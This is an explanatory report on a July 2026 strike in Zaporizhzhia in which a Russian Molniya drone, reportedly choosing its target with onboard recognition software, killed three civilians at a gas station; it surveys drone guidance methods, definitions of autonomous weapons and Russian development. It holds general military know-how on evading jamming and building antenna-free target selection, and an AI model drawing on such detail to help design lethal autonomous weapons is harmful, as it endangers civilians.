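# The autonomous Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026

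## What is an autonomous drone, and how are attack drones usually guided?

On 6 July 2026, a cheap Russian attack drone called a Molniya exploded at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The strike drew wider attention seven weeks later, when The New York Times reported that people had chosen the station but the drone's onboard software had picked the final target.

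"Autonomous" can mean several things when applied to a drone. Many aircraft can hold a course or land with nobody at the controls, but hardly anyone would call them autonomous weapons for that reason. For a weapon, the question is whether a person or a program selects the target, and how long before the explosion. One-way attack drones, which carry explosives and blow up on impact, differ widely in this respect even when they look alike from the ground, and the Molniya now flies in several versions.

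### The ordinary Molniya

The Molniya (Russian for "lightning") is a small propeller airplane with a warhead. Many Ukrainian units first encountered it in 2024. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Cheap but dangerous* (2026), Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, deputy head of a company that makes jamming equipment, likened it to a construction kit, with a body of plywood, plastic and aluminum tubes, and motors, optics and radios that come largely from the civilian market, mostly in China. Three soldiers can carry one in ten pieces in their backpacks, according to *Molniya*, a report by the British military broadcaster Forces News. They assemble it near the front and launch it from a pneumatic catapult. It flies at up to 80 km/h for up to 40 minutes.

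Sources give different ranges for the Molniya. Forces News gives 30 km. The Ukrainian analyst Nazarii Barchuk gives the same figure for the enlarged Molniya-2, the most common version, when it carries its usual payload of 3 to 5 kg. *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected*, published by the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press, gives a declared range of up to 40 km. A Ukrainian battalion commander told Ukrainska Pravda that Molniyas operate 50 km or more behind the front line. Each figure is probably right for some drones, since Russian crews load less explosive when they want a drone to fly farther.

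A human pilot normally steers the Molniya. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence* (2025), Ukrainian military intelligence classed it as a first-person-view drone, meaning that an operator watches live video from its camera and steers it into the target. Its targets are mostly supply vehicles, rear positions and clusters of equipment behind the front. The same battalion commander recalled a night when Molniyas burned five or six vehicles on a single road 18 to 20 km back, where drivers had felt safe enough to use their headlights. Since then, Russian units have also used the drone to attack frontline positions and to carry smaller drones. Euromaidan Press reports that they launch up to ten a day on the Zaporizhzhia axis alone.

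### Five ways to guide an attack drone

Pilots usually control the Molniya over a radio link, as they do the small quadcopters that cause most of the deaths at shorter range. The pilot picks the target by eye and can change course or break off until the last second. The drone sends video to the pilot, who sends commands back. A jammer drowns out one of these signals with noise, so either the pilot can't see or the drone stops responding. Russian crews have responded with stronger radios that are better at switching frequencies. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s cheap Molniya drones fly too low for radar*, Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defense minister, described the Molniya's link: video transmitters of 5 to 10 watts, directional antennas, and growing use of pseudo-random hopping between frequencies across a 300–600 MHz range. Ukrainian jammers then have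 to find the right frequency at the right moment or spread their power thinly over all of them. Beskrestnov added that the hopping somewhat reduces the range at which the Russians can control the drone.

With fiber-optic control, video and commands travel along a thin glass fiber that the drone unspools behind it, so jamming the radio has no effect. The pilot still picks the target, and can do so as late as with radio control. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, pointed out in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that guiding weapons by wire is decades old. Russian forces began using the method for drones in 2024, probably because they did not want to wait for image-recognition software to mature. The weight of the spool reduces both warhead size and range, so Russian units use fiber on the Molniya only where they have to cross heavily jammed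 ground, Ukrainska Pravda reported in January 2026, with a photograph of such a drone. Later that year Beskrestnov still described the fiber-optic Molniya as under test, so it was probably not yet common.

A third method needs no pilot and is much older than image recognition. Before launch, sometimes hours before impact, a planner picks a point on the map, and an autopilot flies the drone there using satellite navigation and sensors that track the drone's own motion. Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones originally worked this way. Drones guided by this method have no control link to jam, although jamming or faking the satellite signals can throw them off course. They also don't check what is at the point when they arrive, so the method suits fixed targets such as power plants but is nearly useless against a truck. The Institute for the Study of War has reported that Russian forces now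 pursue moving targets with Shaheds that have cameras and radio control. A pilot steers these drones over a radio link, which Ukraine can jam.

With last-mile guidance, a pilot flies the drone by radio, finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software then stores the image and steers the drone onto the target, even if it moves. A person therefore chooses the target shortly before impact, and jamming close to the target comes too late to matter. Earlier jamming still works, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot before the lock has no target to steer toward. According to the Institute for the Study of War, one Ukrainian manufacturer complained in 2024 that the Russians had put their jammers along the front line instead of beside likely targets, making it hard to keep contact with drones after launch.

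The software has also made mistakes. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3, a larger attack drone, locked on to an armored vehicle and then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. In May 2025 another Ukrainian manufacturer still called the technology "raw", referring to frontline quadcopters whose cameras could not recognize a target at 500 meters. The manufacturer said such guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, and the Molniya is a fixed-wing drone. By January 2026 Beskrestnov had reported Molniyas with machine vision for the final stage of flight.

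Finally, some drones select their own targets. Before launch, people decide where the drone will search and what kinds of object its software can recognize, and they have no role after that. In flight, the software searches the camera image and selects an object to attack, possibly one that no person has seen. The drone has no control link to jam, and if it also navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images, jamming satellite signals doesn't affect it either. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone, flown in groups of two to six, that reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets without an operator authorizing the strike. Euromaidan Press gives a similar account of the newest Molniya, which has a camera and a computer but no control antenna.

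### Why both armies want to do without the pilot

Jamming is the main reason for making drones less dependent on a pilot. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the link to the operator the one critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. Electronic warfare can cut that link, but so can a hill, distance or the curvature of the Earth. A drone like the Molniya flies low to avoid radar, so it drops below the pilot's radio horizon sooner than a high-flying aircraft. The pilot can lose the video feed during the final descent even without jamming.

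Operating the link also takes people. According to Bondar and Mande, it typically takes three to six people to get one first-person-view drone onto a target, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload and a commander to approve the attack. Many of these crews work within reach of enemy drones and artillery, and their transmissions can reveal their location. Controlling the drone over fiber avoids these transmissions but still requires a crew. If a drone needs nobody after launch, an army can move its people farther back or have the same people launch many more drones.

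Euromaidan Press stresses another advantage for the attacker. Ukraine detects many drones by their radio emissions and stops many of them with inexpensive jammers. A drone that transmits nothing gives less warning, and the defenders have to shoot it down, which costs more. Better jamming therefore gives an enemy more reason to use drones that don't need a pilot.

Both sides face this pressure. Ukraine developed drones that lock on to an image largely because Russian jamming was cutting its pilots off from their drones. In May 2025 its government announced a carrier drone that could find and strike targets up to 300 km away with two smaller drones. The Institute for the Study of War judged the following month that neither army was using such systems at scale, but a year later Bondar and Mande described automatic target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine.

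### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Even specialists use "autonomous" in more than one sense. In its paper, CSIS says that no one has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest, but also that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The two statements are consistent only if the first uses a stricter definition. "End-to-end" autonomy seems to require a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route and chooses how to strike. A drone can fall well short of that and still select its own target.

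International forums have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, defines them in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, sensor readings trigger an attack when they match a generalized "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where, according to a newer ICRC paper (2026).

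The ICRC's definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it covers landmines. But it excludes many systems described as autonomous in headlines. A drone is not an autonomous weapon just because it navigates by itself or "locks on" to a target that a person has already defined.

The Pentagon's wording is close to the Red Cross's. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive binds only the American military, does not ban such weapons, and exempts mines. It also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Their software may track and identify objects, rank the ones already selected and home in on them, as long as the operator keeps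 the choice of target. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than tanks in general or one model of tank.

A Molniya flown by a pilot, over radio or fiber, is not an autonomous weapon under either definition. Neither is one with last-mile guidance, which is semi-autonomous in American terms. One sent to preset coordinates probably isn't autonomous either, since a person chose the location and nothing the drone senses there triggers the attack. A drone that selects its own target with its onboard system is an autonomous weapon.

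The Pentagon's directive is unclear when people choose something broader than an object and narrower than a region. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 essay on the online law and security forum Just Security, gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the drones search for them one by one. The directive does not settle whether an operator selected those tanks. The essay recommends tightening the phrase, which the Pentagon could do when it updates the directive, as a White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered it to do within 90 days. Bondar and Mande want the update to also cover the software that assigns targets to whole fleets of drones.

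Much public debate refers to a "loop" instead of these categories. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to the directive's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons, and calls a weapon with neither safeguard "human out of the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that "human in the loop" had never appeared in official American policy, and the current glossary doesn't include it either.

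How a weapon is classified can depend as much on the rules for its use as on its engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can carry out a whole mission under supervision. But in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive said an operator must still make the final decision on each target, a policy that puts a human in the loop.

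Either kind of supervision, however, needs a working connection so that someone can see what the drone sees and send it orders. Jamming can cut that connection in mid-flight. A drone built without a control antenna, fiber or other data link has no connection to jam, but nobody on the Russian side can call off its attack after launch.

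## What happened at the gas station on 6 July 2026?

On the day of the strike, regional governor Ivan Fedorov and Ukraine's State Emergency Service reported an ordinary drone attack with a rising number of casualties. Details of how the drones approached and where the fatal one exploded come from the Times report, as summarized by two independent Russian news outlets, Meduza (*NYT*, 2026) and The Insider.

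### The hour of the attack

Zaporizhzhia, the capital of a region that the front line runs through, had been under attack for days. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026), drones damaged a meat plant on 2 July. The next day, guided bombs killed one person at a factory and drones killed a worker at a parcel office. More strikes damaged an apartment building on 4 July. The regional administration reported 1,163 Russian strikes, 782 of them with drones, on 45 settlements in the region on 6 July. Bilous, Sokolovskyi and colleagues (2026) compiled these figures for a Ukrainian military research center in *Інформаційні матеріали щодо ведення бойових дій*.

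Most of the country's attention that morning was on Kyiv. Russia had fired 68 missiles and 351 drones at the capital and the surrounding region overnight, killing 19 people in the city and nine in the region, according to Ukrainian Photographers' *Tragedy in Vyshneve and ballistic strikes on the capital* (2026). A drone strike with two or three dead was minor news by comparison, which may be partly why the gas station attack drew little notice abroad until August.

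In Zaporizhzhia, Fedorov warned residents about drones and reported explosions 20 minutes later. He then wrote that Russian forces had been attacking gas stations in the city since morning and that one strike had injured three people. 24 Kanal's *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя* (2026), which reported this at 09:57, mentioned no deaths. At 16:33, Shpodareva's *Удар по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) cited the emergency service as saying that one person was dead, ten were injured, and a gas station and several cars were damaged. KP.UA's *РФ знову атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) gave the same toll at 17:23, when rescuers and police were still working at the scene.

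The time of the fatal explosion remains uncertain. Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* put it in the afternoon, but the emergency service called it a morning attack in its evening statement. The file names of the service's photographs of the damaged station contain the time 15:44, so the drone had probably exploded by then. The afternoon seems somewhat more likely, because the photographs came nearly six hours after Fedorov reported three injured, and a strike with eleven casualties would probably have made the news sooner. But if the emergency service was right, the three people in Fedorov's morning report may have been the first known victims of the same explosion.

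### Where the drone exploded

According to Meduza, the fatal drone was one of a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Russian forces launched the drones at the city in successive large attacks. Some exploded, but others failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, so Ukrainian investigators had hardware to examine.

Investigators concluded from wreckage and recovered data that onboard software chose the target. The software had reportedly learned to recognize propane tanks, and many Ukrainian gas stations store liquefied gas for cars in tanks above ground. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded close by, without reaching any tank.

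Fedorov gave a different location that evening, saying that the drone had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars parked there. The two versions are similar, since a building at the edge of a gas station could be described as either on its grounds or near it, and an explosion there could easily have damaged the cars. Fedorov was summarizing the attack within hours, whereas the investigators had weeks to work out the flight path, so their version is the better guide to where the drone exploded. However, it reached the public through a newspaper and then through summaries of that newspaper's report.

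Fedorov's statement and the investigators' account could also describe different impacts, if more than one drone from the group came down at or near the station. Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports where the other drones fell.

Most likely, the drone hit the building or exploded just beside it, and the blast reached people and cars at the station. Its target was probably the propane tanks, but Meduza mentions them only as an example of what such a drone might select after reaching the place its operator had chosen. Either way, the explosion that killed the three victims happened short of the target.

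### The dead and the injured

The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. All three were civilians.

The official toll changed several times in the first day. At 21:22 RBC-Ukraine reported Fedorov's statement that the strike had killed an 18-year-old woman and a 41-year-old man and injured nine people, including an eight-year-old boy. Three minutes later, Shpodareva (2026), in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, gave the same toll, citing the emergency service, and listed the injured as five women, three men and the boy. Five of the nine were in the hospital.

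The woman was almost certainly Bubynets and the man Svirin. The one-year difference in her age may be a mistake, since officials were also unsure of the boy's age, which they first gave as 11. Neither evening statement mentions Karpiy.

The death toll seems to have risen to three overnight. Regionews.UA's *Понад 1,1 тисячі ударів за добу* (2026) reported three dead and 28 injured at 07:16 on 7 July, but as totals for the previous day's attacks across the region. Bilous and colleagues attribute the same numbers to attacks on the city and the surrounding district. Ukrainian Photographers list three dead, including an 18-year-old woman, and 28 injured, including an eight-year-old boy. They list this toll under 7 July, the day it was reported, but the victims' ages link it to the gas station.

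If nobody else died in the city or district on 6 July, the third death in those totals was Karpiy's, and he died, or officials learned of his death, between 21:25 and 07:16. If the third person died somewhere else, Karpiy died later.

The last count of injured for the gas station alone was nine, reported that evening. The 28 injured reported the next morning include people hurt elsewhere, so using that figure for the station would overstate its injured roughly threefold. The station's final toll may have been three dead and eight injured, though no official count confirms this. At 16:33 the emergency service counted one dead and ten injured, and by evening it counted two dead and nine injured. Both counts add up to eleven, as one would expect if Svirin was first counted among the injured and then died. If the same happened with Karpiy, eight injured people survived.

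### Attacks on other gas stations

Russian forces had been attacking gas stations for weeks before 6 July. In Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 7, injure 70 across Ukraine over past day* (2026), Sumy region governor Oleh Hryhorov counted 13 attacks on stations in his region in June, with several days of the month left. He said the attacks were meant to disrupt logistics and the supply of fuel to communities. The fuel company Ukrnafta (2026) said Russian attacks had destroyed more than 30 of its stations in the first seven months of the year. On 28 July, Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure almost 70 across Ukraine* (2026) described the campaign as ongoing.

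Stations in Zaporizhzhia came under attack repeatedly:

- In early June a strike injured two people, according to Ukrinform's *Two injured in Russian strike on gas station in Zaporizhzhia* (2026).
- On 23 June a drone injured a 23-year-old woman and damaged a station's building, canopy and metal supports, according to UNN's *Russians attacked a gas station and a parking lot in Zaporizhzhia* (2026).
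- On 9 July, three days after the fatal strike, another drone burned down a station and the cars around it. ForUA's *Вибухи у Запоріжжі* (2026) reported one dead and at least three injured, and Ukrainian Photographers later put the number of wounded at four.
- On 3 August a drone attack injured three people at a station, according to ZMINA's *Russian strike on petrol station in Ukraine’s Dnipropetrovsk Oblast kills three* (2026).

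Elsewhere, Russian forces attacked gas stations with several kinds of weapon and sometimes hit many in one night. hromadske's *Russian attacks on five Dnipropetrovsk Oblast gas stations kill 1, injure 3* described fires at all five stations after the 1 July attack. The table lists this and other attacks that caused casualties outside Zaporizhzhia.

| Date (2026) | Place | Reported weapon | Dead | Injured | Source |
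|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Kherson region | Drone | 1 | 11 | Ukrinform |
| 24–25 June | Sumy, three strikes | Drones | 0 | 8 | Kyiv Independent |
| 1 July | Dnipropetrovsk region, five stations | Not specified | 1 | 3 | hromadske |
| 4 July | Sumy | Drone | 0 | 3 | 24 Kanal |
| 5 July | Izium, Kharkiv region | Rocket artillery, by early accounts | 1 | 4 | 24 Kanal |
| 8 July | Odesa region | Ballistic missile | 4 | 7 | Ukrainian Photographers |
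| 28 July | Kholmy, Chernihiv region | Gerbera drone | 0 | 1 | Kyiv Independent |
| 3 August | Shyroke, Dnipropetrovsk region | Not specified | 3 | 6 | ZMINA |

The attack in Shyroke killed as many people as the one in Zaporizhzhia. The dead were an emergency worker, his eight-year-old son and Tetiana Volkova, who worked at the station. The missile strike in the Odesa region killed more people. The fatal strike in Zaporizhzhia therefore stands out for the drone's guidance rather than its target or death toll.

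Of these attacks, only the one on 6 July has a reported link to autonomous drones. The attacks in Izium and the Odesa region used rockets and a ballistic missile. The strike on Kholmy used a Gerbera, which is a different aircraft from the Molniya, and the report of that strike does not mention autonomous targeting. Reports of the remaining attacks mention drones without giving the type or do not specify the weapon, so they do not show whether a pilot, preset coordinates or onboard software guided it.

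The same type of drone could have been used in some of the other strikes in Zaporizhzhia, including the June strikes on the city's stations and the other station attacks that Fedorov reported on the morning of 6 July. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones there since May, and according to Meduza, investigators had already found similar wreckage before 6 July, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna. Investigators would need wreckage from a specific strike to connect it to an autonomous drone.

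## How did Russia come to use autonomous Molniya drones?

The autonomous Molniya seems to combine two existing Russian drones. It has the cheap airframe of the ordinary Molniya, which Russian crews were already launching in large numbers. Its electronics closely resemble those of the V2U, a rarer attack drone that appeared over Ukraine in early 2025. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, tracked both drones in public posts and interviews, and he is the only source for much of the chronology.

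### The V2U

According to Beskrestnov, the V2U first appeared in Sumy, in northeastern Ukraine, in February 2025 and later became more common in the east. Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine's electronic warfare* relays his description without naming the drone. The V2U carried a 14-megapixel camera, an Nvidia Jetson computer to process the images, and more than 100 gigabytes of storage. A laser rangefinder helped it find its position on a stored map of ground heights. It could fly up to 80 km with a 3 kg payload. Beskrestnov considered it less common than the Lancet and thought the Russian military was probably testing it in combat.

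The early V2U also had satellite navigation and a 4G (LTE) modem. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* explains that the drone carried a Ukrainian SIM card and sent data over a Ukrainian mobile network. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, a pilot could use this link to fly the drone by video and attack a target manually. Either the pilot or the software could therefore have chosen the target in an early V2U attack.

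Russia then removed the modem. In September 2025 Mezha, Ukrainska Pravda's technology site, published Beskrestnov's photograph of the empty space where earlier models had carried a modem. Kateryna Bondar writes in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, while those it intercepted in October and November had no communication system.

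V2Us often flew in groups. Beskrestnov reported groups of two to six, and Bondar describes six or seven in formation at staggered heights. When air defenses shot one down, the others reportedly took evasive action and regrouped, seemingly without needing constant radio contact. Bondar suggests that the drones' cameras recognized markings painted on each other's wings, but says this is unconfirmed.

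Bondar reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. She treats this as evidence that the drones chose the target as a group. But V2Us still carried modems at the time, so a pilot could have redirected them. Later V2Us, which had no link to a pilot, better support her broader conclusion that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

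Russian engineers also built a reconnaissance version of the V2U. They replaced the warhead with extra batteries and added a parachute so that the drone could land after its mission. Developers could use any pictures it brought back of roads, vehicles and buildings to improve recognition software.

### Target tracking on piloted Molniyas

The Molniya became more automated in smaller steps. Bondar dates the first reports of its use in battle to May 2024, when it had little autonomy. In October 2025 Beskrestnov pointed to intercepted video in which a Molniya used machine vision to lock on to its target. He said the system was mainly for distant targets, where the radio link disappears as the drone nears the ground (Roman Kohanets, *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*). Small quadcopters had used such software since early 2024, but it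 is harder to keep a fixed-wing drone on target in wind.

This was last-mile guidance. In the same month, StateWatch's *“Molniya” with AI* (2025) described the technology as a video tracker marketed as artificial intelligence. Bondar similarly writes that the software follows a moving object that contrasts with its background, but it can't tell an armored vehicle from anything else. She found that every mass-produced version of the Molniya had this feature by early 2026.

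Other additions followed within weeks. In November 2025 the Russian military's television channel, Zvezda, said the Molniya-2 had gained an autopilot. According to the Russian site www1.ru (2025), the autopilot kept the drone on course through a jammed area until the pilot regained control. In December, ArmyInform's *Enemy adapted the “Molniya” drone for Aerial Reconnaissance* (2025) described the Molniya-2R, a reconnaissance version with two small onboard computers and a second camera with tenfold zoom. Russian engineers had put computers into this version at least half a year before the strike.

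In public, Russia continued to describe the Molniya's AI as help for a pilot, consistent with last-mile guidance. In early May, www1.ru's *“Molniya-2” drones, invulnerable to electronic warfare, have received a new combat function* (2026) quoted a crew member with the call sign Artist. He said the drone could finish an attack by itself from up to 500 m away if it lost contact, and that this suited beginners, who struggle with the final dive. Later that month, the Defense Ministry said the Molniya-2's software could track and pursue targets by machine vision, according to www1.ru's *The internal components of the "Molniya-2" drones* (2026).

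### A Molniya without an antenna

On 1 July 2026 Beskrestnov reported that a Molniya with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer, had struck a Ukrainian facility. According to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*, this combination had previously appeared only on the V2U. Beskrestnov predicted that most drones would soon fly to an assigned area, search for targets and attack without a pilot.

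He also suggested that the two drones were connected. TechRadar quotes him as writing that "the enemy is using the V2U platform to train its neural network". Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026), a Russian report on the same post, presents this as a supposition. On 7 July, he told Radio NV that the Russians had been trying to train a network for several years and that he thought they had succeeded.

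His theory is plausible. According to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), he found the Molniya's system visually very similar to the V2U's and said it usually ran YOLOv5, a widely available object-recognition program. Bondar reports that the V2U uses YOLOv5 too. Many developers use the program, so the shared software alone is weak evidence, but the matching hardware makes a shared origin more likely. The V2U could also collect training images, because early models could send video over the mobile network and the reconnaissance version could carry it home.

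The two drones may also have shared a type of target. Gwara Media (2026), a news outlet in Kharkiv, reports that Russian forces used V2Us to attack gas stations in that city in May 2026. If so, Russian developers may already have trained the V2U's software to recognize something at a gas station before they put similar software on the Molniya.

On 3 July, three days before the strike, Beskrestnov gave a stronger warning. Iryna Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, quotes him as saying that the Russians had begun deploying the autonomous Molniya in Zaporizhzhia "en masse". He told people that a drone detector would no longer save them. He said the military would quietly look for countermeasures and that his main aim was to raise awareness.

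### Testing or mass deployment?

Ukraine's statement that testing in Zaporizhzhia began in May became public through a Times report in late August, according to Meduza. That start date is one or two months earlier than Beskrestnov's first public report. Officials may have known in May and said nothing, or investigators may have recognized what older wreckage was only after seeing several examples. The earliest date supported by evidence from the time is late June, when Ukrainian units say they shot down their first AI-equipped Molniyas.

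Within a week, Ukrainians described Russia's use of the new Molniya as both "testing" and "mass deployment". sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026), citing Ukrainian units, reported on 8 July that Russia was "actively testing" the new version. An army can test a drone in combat with a few dozen, changing the software as it learns what works, while mass deployment implies steady production and crews who launch the drones routinely. Both descriptions could be accurate if Russia was testing the drones by launching them in groups, day after day.

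sUAS News also provides the nearest thing to a count, saying that the Russians typically launch up to ten "such Molniyas" at various times of day. Euromaidan Press applies the same figure to Molniyas in general. It more likely refers to the autonomous version, because the region recorded hundreds of drone strikes on 6 July alone, and ten Molniyas of all kinds would be surprisingly few. It also fits the group of about six that flew at the city that day. Even at ten a day since the beginning of May, Russia would have launched fewer than 700 autonomous Molniyas in the area by the time of the strike.

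That is small compared with the total for all Molniyas. Beskrestnov told Radio NV that Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 a month, or about 1,000 a day along the whole front. His figure may be too high. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 1, 2026* (2026) cites a Ukrainian General Staff count of 60,849 Russian drones of all types lost in June, so by his figure Molniyas would have made up about half. Bondar cites only about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025. Even if Beskrestnov overstated the total several times over, autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia were still a small share of it.

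"En masse" therefore probably meant that the drones had become a regular threat to one city but were used far less often than ordinary Molniyas. On 7 July Beskrestnov went further, saying that Russia was using AI on regular Molniyas "on all fronts". He gave no number, and his description could include piloted drones with target tracking.

### The Varyag brigade and Rubicon

Ukrainian accounts from the days after the strike name the 50th Separate Unmanned Systems Brigade "Varyag" as the unit flying the autonomous Molniyas. The attribution is weak. sUAS News cites "preliminary data" and Euromaidan Press cites "preliminary Ukrainian assessments", but neither describes the evidence. The two articles appeared a day apart and describe the same interceptions, so they probably draw on one Ukrainian assessment. Neither connects the brigade to the gas station strike.

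Rubicon's role is even less clear. Euromaidan Press reports that the brigade operates alongside Rubicon, which could mean that both units fly the drone. sUAS News says only that both are among the main users of new drone technology in the area, so Rubicon may not have flown the autonomous Molniya.

Both sides agree that Russia tests new drones in the region. On 12 July the Russian state outlet RT (2026) reported that Russian forces were using the contested zone there to test new drones and ground robots.

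### How Russia develops such drones

Bondar's study helps explain how the V2U's technology could reach a mass-produced drone so quickly. She drew on official documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign experts. She treats the V2U and the Molniya separately. She cites events up to March 2026, before the first reports of autonomous Molniyas, so her Molniya chapter covers only versions with target tracking.

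Civilian engineers and volunteers outside the official defense industry built the first Molniyas in garages and improved them with advice from soldiers at the front. Once the design had proved effective, the state paid to expand production and put a company called Sudoplatov in charge. Bondar sees this as a pattern in which the Russian government lets small groups experiment, then finances what works in combat.

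She contrasts this with Kronshtadt, a private company that depends on state contracts. In 2021 Kronshtadt presented plans for a large unmanned aircraft that would command up to ten small drones, also called Molniya. Bondar found no evidence that such a swarm ever reached the front. By August 2025 industry observers expected the company to go bankrupt.

Low cost is another part of the explanation. The Molniya originally cost about $300, and a version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. Meduza puts the price of the Nvidia computers found in the autonomous Molniyas at a few hundred dollars. Adding one could double the cost of the simplest Molniya, but it would still be far cheaper than a Lancet. Russia had also been shifting toward Molniyas for other reasons, and by April 2026 Beskrestnov was reporting that Russian forces used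 fewer expensive attack drones and more Molniyas, according to Euromaidan Press.

Russian developers save on software too. Bondar argues that they mostly adapt existing foreign AI models to narrow military tasks, because Russia can't compete with the United States or China in building the most advanced ones. Ben Dubow makes a similar argument in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (The Moscow Times, 2026). An object-recognition program needs far less computing power than a large language model, but it needs many pictures of the objects it must find, taken from the angles and heights at which a drone will see them.

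Russian companies have several ways of getting such pictures. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, also sells drones that inspect energy facilities and look for fires, and Bondar found signs that the company's civilian and military drones share software. Kronshtadt offers a system called Mushtra-E that retrains recognition software on images from an army's own drones, including at bases in the field. No evidence connects either company to the autonomous Molniya. But a developer with fresh images and a system like Mushtra-E could teach an existing drone to recognize a new type of target without changing its hardware.

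Bondar thinks training matters more than hardware. Project Archangel, a volunteer group founded in 2022, opened schools in about 20 Russian cities and trained thousands of people in courses lasting two to three months. The Defense Ministry created Rubicon in August 2024, partly on this model, and brought experienced volunteer units into it. Rubicon's members fight, and they also set up drone schools in sectors of the front to teach new tactics, while its engineers learn what went wrong. The Unmanned Systems Forces, a new branch of the military set up in 2025, now spreads these methods more widely.

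Some contract soldiers reach the front after only three weeks of training, often with poor equipment. Software that takes over the difficult part of an attack is especially useful to an army in this position, as Artist's remark about beginners suggests.

### The Molniya since the strike

In an interview that Gwara Media summarized on 4 September, Beskrestnov described a much wider rollout, saying Russia had put AI on its cheapest drone "across the entire frontline". He again did not say how many drones had it. He said Ukraine had started using AI to search for targets before Russia did and had its own prototypes, but had no drone cheap enough to deploy it as widely.

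In November, Ukrainian paratroopers struck a site near Huliaipole, in the Zaporizhzhia region, from which Russian forces launched and controlled Molniyas, according to Militarnyi's *Huliaipole, Ukraine* (2026). The autonomous version has therefore not replaced the piloted one.

In December, Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the Molniya family and named 20 companies involved in production. The main manufacturer is now Atlant-Aero, in the southern Russian city of Taganrog. Militarnyi's *Russia Already Has Six Versions of the Molniya Drones* (2026) lists two attack versions, the reconnaissance Molniya-2R, an interceptor, the four-engine Molniya-13 and the gasoline-powered Molniya-DVS, which can carry up to 16 kg. None of the six is an AI version, most likely because the autonomous Molniya is an ordinary attack version with different electronics. That would also make it hard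 to count from production figures.

The newer Molniya models are larger. Olena Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that the Molniya-13 is entering mass production and appearing on more parts of the front. She also cites a Ukrainian officer who thinks drones with warheads of up to 5 kg can no longer do much to disrupt supplies behind the lines. If he is right, Russia may have less use for the small Molniya against military traffic.

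In July Beskrestnov had predicted that Russia would put similar software on its long-range Shaheds. On 2 December, according to Kryzhanivska, Russian forces struck Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. She writes that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, but "autonomous guidance" can also mean only that a drone navigates without satellite signals. It is unclear from her account whether the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets.

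## How can a drone find and choose a target without a pilot?

The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia reportedly found its own way and chose its own target. According to Meduza, investigators believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, and that it can use stored pictures of the terrain to stay on course. Near the destination, object-recognition software searches the camera image for the kinds of object its developers trained it to find. The drone then chooses one of the detected objects as its target and steers toward it.

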